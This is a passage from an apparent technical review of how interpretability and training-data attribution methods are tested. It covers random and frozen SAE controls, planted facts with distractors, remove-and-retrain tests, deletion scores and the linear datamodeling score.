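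Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An SAE that only matches neurons on one of these tasks adds little for that task, because neurons need no further training.

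*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss within 2.9% of its original value. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, understanding one prediction of a large model may require reading a great many descriptions. An SAE could still be worth training if it needs far fewer features for the same prediction.

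### Choosing the right control

A tie means something different for each control, so the choice depends on what someone wants to claim about the features.

| Control | What stays trained | What a tie suggests about the score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on a random network | The SAE | It doesn't require anything the language model learned |
| Frozen encoder | The language model, the decoder and the thresholds | It doesn't require features to learn which texts activate them |
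| Frozen decoder | The language model and the encoder | It doesn't require learned directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The language model, the encoder and part of each direction | It doesn't require directions to move far from their starting points |
| Single neurons | The language model | It doesn't require a dictionary |

A frozen SAE takes a trained model's activations as input, so a trained SAE matching it doesn't show that the features are independent of the model. Scoring higher than a random network doesn't show that the dictionary was necessary, because the trained model's raw neurons might also score higher than one.

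Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions with the same data and settings as the new SAE, repeating the runs where possible, and reading each score separately. In their experiments, each run took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so most groups that train SAEs can do this.

Averages can hide a minority of good features, as Heap and colleagues' entropy measurements show. Someone who relies on a particular feature should compare it with the control's best features, not their average. For example, if a feature supposedly detects deception, the tester could search the random network's SAE for the feature that best separates the same deceptive and honest texts. This search should cover as many features as the original one did, because a larger search is more likely to find a good match by chance. If the random network's best feature separates the texts equally well, they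 probably differ in wording, and the original feature may be detecting only that difference.

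## Planting a known cause beside a look-alike

Random controls can show that an explanation depends on what a model learned, but not that it identifies the right cause. To test that, the tester must know the cause, and the surest way to know it is to plant it. The tester trains a model on an invented fact or a false clue, checks that the model learned it, and then checks whether the explanation method identifies it.

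A planted cause isn't enough if it also looks like the query. Suppose a tester invents a country and trains a model on "The capital of Zorvia is Tarsk". For the query "The capital of Zorvia is", an influence function and a keyword search would both return that sentence, so the test couldn't tell them apart. Two changes would separate them:

- State the fact in other words, such as "The government of Zorvia sits in Tarsk".
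- Add a distractor, such as "The capital of Ostrel is Tarsk", which copies the query's wording and even the answer but contains nothing about Zorvia.

A method that follows resemblance should now rank the distractor first, while one that follows causes should prefer the sentence about the government.

A distractor should match the true documents in everything a method might use, apart from the cause. The distractor above lacks the name "Zorvia", so a search that weights rare words heavily could still find the right sentence. If distractors are much shorter than the true documents, a method may fail only because it favours short texts. Both problems occur in the most thorough experiment of this kind.

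### Invented functions

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on invented functions. Each function returns one fixed value, whatever its input. They added new tokens to the vocabulary for the functions and values, so the model couldn't have learned the facts anywhere else.

Another language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets. None of the documents contains the phrase "the output of" or gives the function an input between 1 and 100. The test questions do both, as in "The output of f7(67) is", where the right answer is the token v7. A model that answers correctly must have learned the rule, because the test sentences don't appear in the training documents.

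The researchers could add a distractor for every document, of the form "The output of g7(12) is v7". It repeats the question's wording and ends in the right answer, but describes a different function.

The experiments varied one property of the data at a time, including the number of documents per function and the presence of distractors. The measure is recall, the share of a function's N documents that appear among the N highest-ranked documents. A random ranking scores about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The table gives the results for 50 functions.

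| Method | 1 document each | 50 documents each | 1 document each, with distractors | 50 documents each, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Final-layer embeddings | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Redundancy hurt TRAK far more than EK-FAC. Part of TRAK's drop occurs because the standard version compresses a gradient of 130 million numbers to 4,000. A version that kept about 127,000 numbers dropped only from 0.97 to 0.51. But EK-FAC was no more robust to distractors than TRAK. Its recall, averaged over all document counts, was 0.59 without distractors and 0.06 with them.

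BM25 could match on the function's name, which the distractors lack. The gradient methods failed by ranking texts shaped like the question above texts about the same function. They did not reduce to BM25 here, since they would then have scored as well as it did.

The distractors have some effect on the model. The models answered every question correctly when there were at least five documents per function and no distractors, but average accuracy ranged from 78% to 99% when distractors were added. So a method isn't wrong just because it gives a distractor some influence. But a distractor never mentions f7, so it can't be where the model learned that f7 returns v7.

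A second task used invented sorting rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other luggage to the Cedar queue. The questions described new kinds of item with new combinations of properties. No gradient method averaged more than 0.19 on this task. BM25 again scored 1.00, because words such as "red strap" occur in both the question and the right documents. The task had no distractors, since the rules share no property words and look-alikes would have been hard to write.

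### How averaging hides the evidence

Yu and colleagues scored each token separately and found that the evidence for an answer is in a few tokens. The usual score averages over the whole document, which dilutes this evidence.

Document length accounts for much of the failure. The fact documents have about 240 tokens and the distractors about 12. If three tokens in a fact document contribute 8 each and the rest contribute nothing, the average is 24/240, or 0.1. A distractor whose tokens contribute 2.4 in total averages 2.4/12, or 0.2, so it ranks higher even though its total is a tenth as large. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44.

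The loss function also weakens the evidence. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is related to the gradient of the log-odds loss by:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)])

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so a token that states a well-learned fact adds almost nothing to the score.

TRAK applies a similar factor to whole documents, multiplying each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and 0.007 to 0.009 for the true documents, which the model had memorised. It therefore gave the distractors an advantage of roughly twentyfold or more.

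The repair uses the log-odds gradient for the training documents and averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table gives recall averaged over document counts.

| Task | Method | Usual score | Top ten tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions | EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
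| Functions with distractors | Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors | EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | Gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules | EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. One exception was TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, which still scored only 0.13 with distractors. Yu and colleagues suspect that the way it scales gradients favours short documents, but they haven't checked this.

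The near-perfect scores on the function task may be less impressive than they look, because a simple baseline could probably match them. Every function has its own value, so without distractors, searching for a value such as v7 would find exactly the right documents. With distractors, counting how often v7 occurs would probably be enough, because a fact document demonstrates the function on four inputs and a distractor gives the value once.

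The repaired score may work partly like a count of answer tokens. With the log-odds gradient, the answer tokens' share of the top ten was 3 to 11 times their share of the whole document. Distractors that repeat the value several times would test this well. The shortcut isn't available for the sorting rules, because every document names both queues. EK-FAC's rise from 0.19 to 0.55 on that task is therefore better evidence that the repair helps find causes.

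### Removing a pattern from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues worked with natural text and took out a real cause instead of adding an invented one. They trained small language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical patterns, as well as facts such as which city is the capital of a country. For each pattern or set of facts, they did the following:

1. Remove the sentences that contain the pattern or support the facts.
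2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on what remains.
3. Keep the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank a sample of the full corpus by influence on these items, and count how many of the top ten sentences show the pattern or name both entities of the fact.

The third step matters because a model can often learn a pattern from other evidence. When the sentences were missing, accuracy on reflexive pronouns such as "himself" fell from 75% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy at telling "there are few" from the ungrammatical "there are all" fell only from 98% to 91%.

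Each grammatical test item is a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ only in the pattern being tested. The researchers scored each training sentence by its contrast, which is its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Suppose a sentence about an injured boy has an influence of 0.5 on both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Its contrast is zero, although it shares their topic. If "He taught himself to swim" has influences of 0.4 and 0.1 on the same two sentences, its contrast is 0.3. The subtraction removes most of the influence that comes from shared topic and wording.

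The table shows the percentage of top-ten sentences that contained the pattern, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Gradient similarity leaves out curvature, which the other two methods approximate in different ways.

| Minimal pair | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
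| There are few cars / There are all cars | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

Influence functions did worse on facts. At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities for the model trained on general text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia.

Someone investigating a real answer usually has no incorrect counterpart to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as subtraction did for facts and the last two patterns in the table, but clearly worse for the first two.

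### Where word search wins and loses

BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, more than three times the score of the best influence method. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test rewards word matching on this pattern. The researchers identified reflexive sentences by searching for the pronouns themselves, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun. Subtracting BM25's scores for the two sentences therefore amounts to searching for "himself", and every sentence that contains it counts as correct.

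For "I'm not playing anymore", the target sentences contain words such as "anymore", but the paired sentences differ in the word "not". BM25's contrast therefore scores sentences with "not" higher, whether or not they contain a target word, and it did worse than the best influence method. BM25 also did worse on "there are few" and on facts. For a pair such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only the country remains after subtraction, so BM25 can't distinguish a sentence about France from one that names both France and Paris. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers used only the correct sentence.

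On questions beginning with "which", BM25 tied with the best influence method. This result is hard to interpret because the two example questions contain the same words in a different order. BM25 ignores word order, so its contrast for such a pair should be zero for every training sentence.

A useful control is to rank the corpus for items that the model hadn't learned from the removed sentences. A method that follows only resemblance should find as many target sentences for these items as for the learned ones. Sindlinger and colleagues found more target sentences for the learned items in nearly every comparison, but the difference was small for reflexives and for the questions. Many of the sentences that influence functions recovered for those two patterns may therefore have ranked high only because they resembled the items.

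Some apparent errors may be real causes. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The labels also contain mistakes. In a manual check, the filter for "which" questions found only 62% of the true cases, and only 62% of the sentences it flagged were true cases.

For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences on the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. This pattern resembles keyword matching but doesn't establish it, partly because the scoring was stricter than the removal. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, the researchers also removed the sentences that named it alone. Some of the 66% may therefore have been among the removed sentences and helped cause the second model's failure, yet they still counted as errors. Sentences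 naming one entity are also far more common than sentences naming both. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so the exact percentages could change with another run.

### Planted clues in photographs

The same design works for images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* describes a classifier trained on pictures in which every bird was pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The classifier could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

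*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* compares 15 kinds of saliency map with two versions of the correct answer. The first is a mask that marks the whole background but not the animal. Most methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, but two scored below 0.08. The second weights this mask by each method's own map of the background without the animal. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second version, including one that had scored 0.075 on the first.

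The second comparison is too easy because part of its correct answer comes from the method being tested. A method that copied the picture would produce nearly the same background with and without the animal, so it would also score well. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82. To separate the network's reliance on the background from the background's visibility, the test would also need a network that receives the same pictures but ignores the background.

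In the accompanying study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling such classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median rating for a normal model was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most participants noticed that the maps didn't mark what they had expected, but some still recommended the model.

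### Clues the user doesn't know about

Unlike a tester who has planted a clue, someone auditing a real model usually doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. For example, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty.

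They checked each model by adding the clue to images that it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the clue's class, they counted the model as relying on the clue. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every clue and class. They then made three comparisons:

- For a model that relies on the clue, they compared its map of an image containing the clue with a mask of the clue. High similarity means that the method can confirm a suspicion.
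- They compared the maps that this model and a normal one give for an image without the clue. High similarity means that a user who has only such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
- They compared the two models' maps for an image with the clue. High similarity means that the method may raise a false alarm about the normal model.

Saliency maps could confirm a known tag or stripe but worked less well for the blurred background. They didn't reliably reveal an unknown clue, and they sometimes marked a clue the model didn't use. An edge detector would show a similar pattern, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network relies on it, and a blur removes edges. This similarity only suggests that the maps track edges, since a network may also respond to a tag without using it to decide.

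The failure on images without the clue is partly a limit of explaining one image at a time. Even a perfectly faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't there. The user first has to find images containing the tag, which is difficult without knowing that the tag matters.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog classifiers, warning half the groups about possible false clues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of training images, the results of a concept test, or only the predictions. A concept test measures how much a prediction depends on something the user has defined in advance, such as stripes. Only the concept test helped people detect the problem, and only when they had been warned and the clue was visible.

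*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown clues. It compares explanations of models that rely on a false clue with explanations of models that don't. Auditors rarely have a clean copy of the model, so in practice they may miss a difference that this comparison can detect.

### When the test rewards resemblance

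Some tests of training-data attribution give high scores for similarity itself. In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues introduced the identical class metric, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as the share of top-ranked training examples that belong to the test example's true class. For a picture of a dog, a program that returned random training images labelled "dog" would get a perfect score without using the model.

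The metric can also penalise a correct explanation. Suppose a model labels an adult's hand as a child's because the X-ray has a hospital tag. The training images responsible are children's X-rays with the same tag, so a ranking that puts them first scores 0. A ranking made up of other adult hands scores 1, although those images didn't cause the mistake.

Adebayo and colleagues use the metric more cautiously, to check whether two models' rankings differ. A test of whether a ranking is right should include cases where the cause and the most similar examples belong to different classes.

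### Planted facts and natural ones

A planted fact has a known source, while natural facts often have many. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a Wikipedia model that learned 659 facts with enough support in its training text. When they removed the supporting sentences and trained again, the new model still got 398 (60%) of these facts right. It must have relied on other evidence, such as typical answers and related facts, or on supporting sentences that the filter missed. We can hardly expect an explanation method to find one decisive sentence for such a fact.

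Yu and colleagues saw a similar result when they tested their repair on the real facts that Akyürek and colleagues had used. They chose 50 facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked training examples, out of about 1.6 million, and retrained the model. The same number of examples were annotated as stating one of the facts, so they could also remove exactly those. The last column gives the drop in accuracy on the 50 facts compared with models retrained on all the data.

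| How the researchers chose the examples | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| Gradient dot product | 8% | 7 |
| Gradient dot product with log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK with log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC with log-odds | 27% | 44 |

Removing every example that states one of the facts did less damage than removing the examples EK-FAC chose, even though most of those don't state the fact. A test based on the annotations would have ranked BM25 far above all six gradient methods, although removing the examples chosen by four of them did more damage. However, the larger drops weren't entirely specific to the facts being tested. With log-odds, accuracy also fell by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other birthplaces, so the model had learned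 how to answer that type of question from some of the removed examples.

The log-odds gradient therefore helps with real facts as well as invented ones. The choice of the top ten tokens matters much less here, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction. This fits the diagnosis, because these training examples are single sentences with less irrelevant text to average over.

Teaching Qwen3.5-4B the invented functions also lowered its score on a general-knowledge test from 49.5% to 31.5%, and to 19.7% when the data included distractors. Gradients from a model changed this much may behave differently from those of an ordinary model that learned a fact among billions of others.

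More realistic distractors would make the test more informative about natural text. In the benchmark, only the true documents contain a function's name, but real documents often mention a person or country without stating the relevant fact. A tester could add documents of normal length that name f7 and repeat v7 without connecting them, such as one that says who wrote f7 and then describes another function that returns v7. Neither the function's name nor a count of the answer token would then identify the true documents, so a method that still found them would have to be using the connection between f7 and v7.

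## Removing what the explanation points to

Planting a cause requires a specially trained model. To check an explanation of an ordinary model, a tester can remove the items the explanation ranks highest, train the model again in the same way, and measure how much its behaviour changes. This test needs three comparison runs. One removes the simple baseline's top items, one removes the same number at random, and one removes nothing. The last is needed because training the same model twice rarely gives identical results.

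Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with a probability of 90%. Retraining it without ten documents lowers the probability to 60% if an influence function chose the documents, 62% if BM25, a word-matching search method, chose them, and 87% if they were chosen at random. Retraining on all the data gives 88%. The influence function found documents that matter to the answer, but removing the documents BM25 chose lowered the probability nearly as much.

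### Removing pixels

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), the best-known version of this test for images, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a saliency map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more the new network's accuracy fell, the better the maps had located information about the class. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting.

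The two controls, a random choice of pixels and an edge filter, don't use the network at all. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random choice, on every dataset and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad didn't help, although it needs 15 maps per image.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than both controls. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps. Squaring alone raised the basic methods slightly above the random choice, probably because a pixel with a large negative gradient ranks last if the signs are kept, even though the network is very sensitive to it.

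Removing pixels at random reduces accuracy surprisingly little. With 90% of the pixels removed, a retrained network reached 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the remaining pixels can make up for the missing ones.

### The shape of the removed region

This redundancy makes randomly chosen pixels a weak control. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared removing random pixels with removing a single randomly placed rectangle of the same area, using photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained network.

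| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither choice uses the network or even the picture, yet the rectangle looks like a much better explanation. Blurring a saliency map has a similar effect because it joins scattered pixels into patches. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods and controls, and the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the network because it uses only the finished map.

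They also prove that a map can improve its ROAR result while losing all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels and the first alone determines the label. One model's map marks the first pixel and another's marks the second, so the map shows which model produced it. A map that always marks the first pixel is the same for both models, but it gets a better ROAR result because removing the marked pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

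The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore come partly from the shape of their maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread over the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on small photographs. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, but Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did well. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought them up to Grad-CAM's level.

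The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the gap is bird-shaped, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that such leaks strongly affect the results. This could make edge-like maps look worse than they are. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces the leak and avoids retraining, cutting computation by up to 99%. Song and colleagues found that blurring improves results on ROAD as well.

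ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. It measures how much information the marked pixels contain about the label, which may not be the information the original network used. A centred blob might do well because it removes a solid area where the subject usually is. A tester should add the blob and a blurred random map to the controls, and credit a method only if it does better than both.

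### Skipping the retraining

To avoid retraining, most researchers alter the test images and give them to the original network. The deletion score replaces pixels with a fill-in value such as black, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the class score after each step. The area under the resulting curve is small if the map ranks the important pixels first. The insertion score starts with an image made entirely of the fill-in value and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

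Removing pixels can lower accuracy simply because the network has never seen images with pixels missing. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.5%. Retraining brought it back to 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than missing information. In an artificial dataset where only 4 of 16 inputs mattered, they also tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing useful inputs.

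The choice of fill-in can also decide which method scores better. Suppose a model computes 3x₁ + x₂ on a two-pixel image with values (1, 5). Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5. Gradient times input gives (3, 5), so it ranks the pixels correctly, while the plain gradient, (3, 1), doesn't. If the fill-in instead darkens a pixel by 1, the output falls by 3 for the first pixel and by 1 for the second, so the plain gradient ranks them correctly and gradient times input doesn't.

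Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) proved results of this kind for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*, where "baseline" means the fill-in value. A fill-in of zero favours gradient times input and integrated gradients, while added uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. They also compared more than 15 saliency methods on a large image classifier with 11 fill-ins, including noise, the average colour and shuffled pixels. The ranking by deletion score varied greatly with the fill-in.

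The ranking by insertion score was more stable, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the score came from images far outside the training data, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image look normal again. The deletion score came mostly from images that were still close to normal.

A more natural fill-in doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the explanation map correctly highlights the snow. A generative model filling in the removed areas will replace the snow with more snow, so the network's answer won't change. Picard and colleagues also found that the fill-ins that removed the most information moved images furthest from the training data. Their own fill-in, an image optimised to produce zero activations just before the network's output layer, gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the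 training data, but testers have to compute a new one for each network. Someone who can't retrain should probably report deletion scores for both the explanation method and the edge filter under several fill-ins, and trust only differences that appear under all of them.

### Removing similar training examples

When an explanation points to training data, the tester removes whole examples, so the model's inputs have no gaps that could distort its predictions. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, trained BERT to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For 50 test examples from each task, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured the change in the probability of the class it had originally predicted.

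| How the researchers chose the examples | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Distance between activations | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Cosine similarity of activations | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
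| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

Removing the most similar examples changed the predictions about as much as removing the most influential ones. On sentence pairs, similarity did better with 50 examples removed and the gradient methods did better with 500. The random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so some of the smaller differences mean little.

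The similarity scores used the fine-tuned model's final activations, so they aren't a simple baseline. The tie suggests that gradients add little to those activations, but it doesn't show that a word search would have done as well. The influence scores used only the last layer, where, as the algebra showed, they are activation similarities weighted by the output errors, so the two kinds of score already had much in common.

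Many of the 500 examples closest to a positive review are probably positive too, and removing 500 positive reviews might lower the probability of "positive" regardless of their content. Removing random examples with the same label, as an additional control, would show how much of the effect comes from the label alone.

When the methods perform equally well, similarity has the advantage of speed. Computing influence over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per test example on a 2015 GPU, while computing similarity took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

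### Stating a fact and changing an answer

Using 5,415 facts and a model with 8 billion parameters, Chang and colleagues checked whether the passages each method retrieved stated the relevant fact and whether training on them changed the model's answer. Retraining the model for every ranking would have taken too much compute, so they measured the effect of training with the test mentioned earlier, one extra training step on each of the top ten passages.

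The table compares BM25, an outside embedding model called Gecko, and TrackStar, the paper's gradient method. The rank column gives the mean reciprocal rank of passages that state the fact, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The change column gives the average rise in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

| Method | Wikipedia sentences: rank | Wikipedia sentences: change | Web passages: rank | Web passages: change |
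|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 59.2 | +0.41 | 68.7 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 62.0 | +0.31 | 63.6 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 36.5 | +0.90 | 33.8 | +2.11 |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52 | – | – |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of the fact, but TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding passages that changed the answer. Even the annotated sentences changed the answer less than the passages TrackStar found did.

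These results are compatible because a passage can affect an answer without stating it. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. TrackStar's top passage was about a different person, a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have learned little about Shumye and inferred the city from the name, and a passage linking the name to Ethiopia could plausibly have influenced that inference. Similarly, a passage that gives a poet's birthplace as Amsterdam supports the inference that his native language was Dutch. A passage that states a fact may add little if the model has already learned it.

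The two measures also favour different methods. Looking for stated facts favours word search, as in the earlier fact-tracing tests. The training test favours gradient methods, because one small training step on document d changes the loss on query q by roughly −η g(q) · g(d), where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss. Influence scores are based on this product of gradients. Even so, the passages chosen by the unscaled product had almost no effect.

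Some of TrackStar's choices were wrong. For example, its top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an ad for a podcast about 1990s nostalgia. TrackStar got better at retrieving passages that state the relevant fact as models grew and trained for longer, which suggests that better models learn facts more from text that states them.

Adding a passage at the end of training can't show where the model first learned the fact, because a passage that taught it early on might have no effect when repeated. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) ran the removal test on a smaller model, using the fact-tracing data from Akyürek and colleagues. BM25 was again better at finding annotated sentences, with a mean reciprocal rank of 77 against 42 for TRAK. But accuracy on the facts fell by 34% after the researchers removed TRAK's choices and retrained, compared with 10% for BM25's choices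 and 12% for the annotated sentences.

The annotations miss indirect evidence. Park and colleagues suggest that a model could also learn a pattern from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" and apply it to Korea.

The same mismatch appears with unsafe training data. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, similarity between the model's own embeddings detected the unsafe examples with an average score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. LESS, a gradient method, averaged 0.63. The researchers then removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained. On three sets of test prompts, the model gave unsafe responses 29%, 80% and 74% of the time after removal by similarity, and 23%, 72% and 55% of the time after removal by LESS. They give no figures for removing 30 random examples.

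### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top ten documents tests only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues proposed, tests all the scores at once by measuring how well they predict the effects of changing the training data.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each half the size of the whole, and train models on each.
2. Measure the model's output on the query after training on each subset.
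3. Predict that output by adding up the method's scores for the documents in the subset.
4. Compute Spearman's correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.

If τᵢ is the score of document i and f(S) is the output after training on subset S, the LDS is the rank correlation, across subsets, between f(S) and the sum of τᵢ over the documents in S. A perfect method scores 1, and one with no predictive value scores about 0.

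In a small example with invented numbers, a model's training data consists of four documents: the Canberra sentence (C), the distractor about Perth (P), an article about Australia's parliament (A) and a recipe (R). An influence method scores them 4, −1, 2 and 0, and BM25 scores them 1.8, 3.1, 1.2 and 0. The tester trains a separate model on each pair of documents and records the probability it gives to "Canberra".

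| Training subset | Measured probability | Sum of influence scores | Sum of BM25 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 0.9 | 6 | 3.0 |
| C and P | 0.7 | 3 | 4.9 |
| C and R | 0.6 | 4 | 1.8 |
| A and R | 0.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| P and A | 0.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| P and R | 0.1 | −1 | 3.1 |

The influence scores put only two neighbouring subsets in the wrong order, so their LDS is 0.94, while BM25's is −0.03. BM25 fails mainly because it gives the highest score to the Perth sentence. In two of the three pairs containing that sentence, it made the right answer less likely than the recipe or the article would have in its place. The usual version of BM25 never gives a negative score, so it can't predict that a document will make the right answer less likely.

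Real scores are much lower than in this example. Park and colleagues' best result for TRAK on a standard set of small photographs was about 0.36. The score also assumes that the effects of documents add up, which fails when two documents state the same fact and either would be enough. No pair of fixed scores can describe their joint effect.

### Training noise and redundant data

LDS values are low partly because retraining on the same subset gives a different output each time. Suppose the choice of subset produces a variance of 1 in the output and training randomness adds a variance of 4. With one model per subset, even perfect predictions of the subset's effect would have a Pearson correlation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the measurements. Averaging five models per subset, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the noise variance to 0.8 and raises the limit to about 0.75. Scores from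 studies that trained different numbers of models per subset are therefore hard to compare, though a method and BM25 tested on the same models have the same limit.

Using more queries doesn't fully solve this. One training run serves all the queries, so their errors are correlated (*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, 2026).

Noise is worst when the tester removes a single example, because the effect is usually tiny. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites evidence that differences between training runs often hide this effect. In a small experiment, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found a correlation near zero between the predicted and measured effects of removing one example, but a clear relationship after averaging over many runs. A low correlation from a few runs is therefore weak evidence against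 a method.

Researchers can also reduce the noise by making the runs as alike as possible. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pairs of training runs that were bit-for-bit identical until one 194-token passage entered a single batch. This isolates the passage's effect in that run, but researchers still need to average over different starting points to find out whether the effect is typical.

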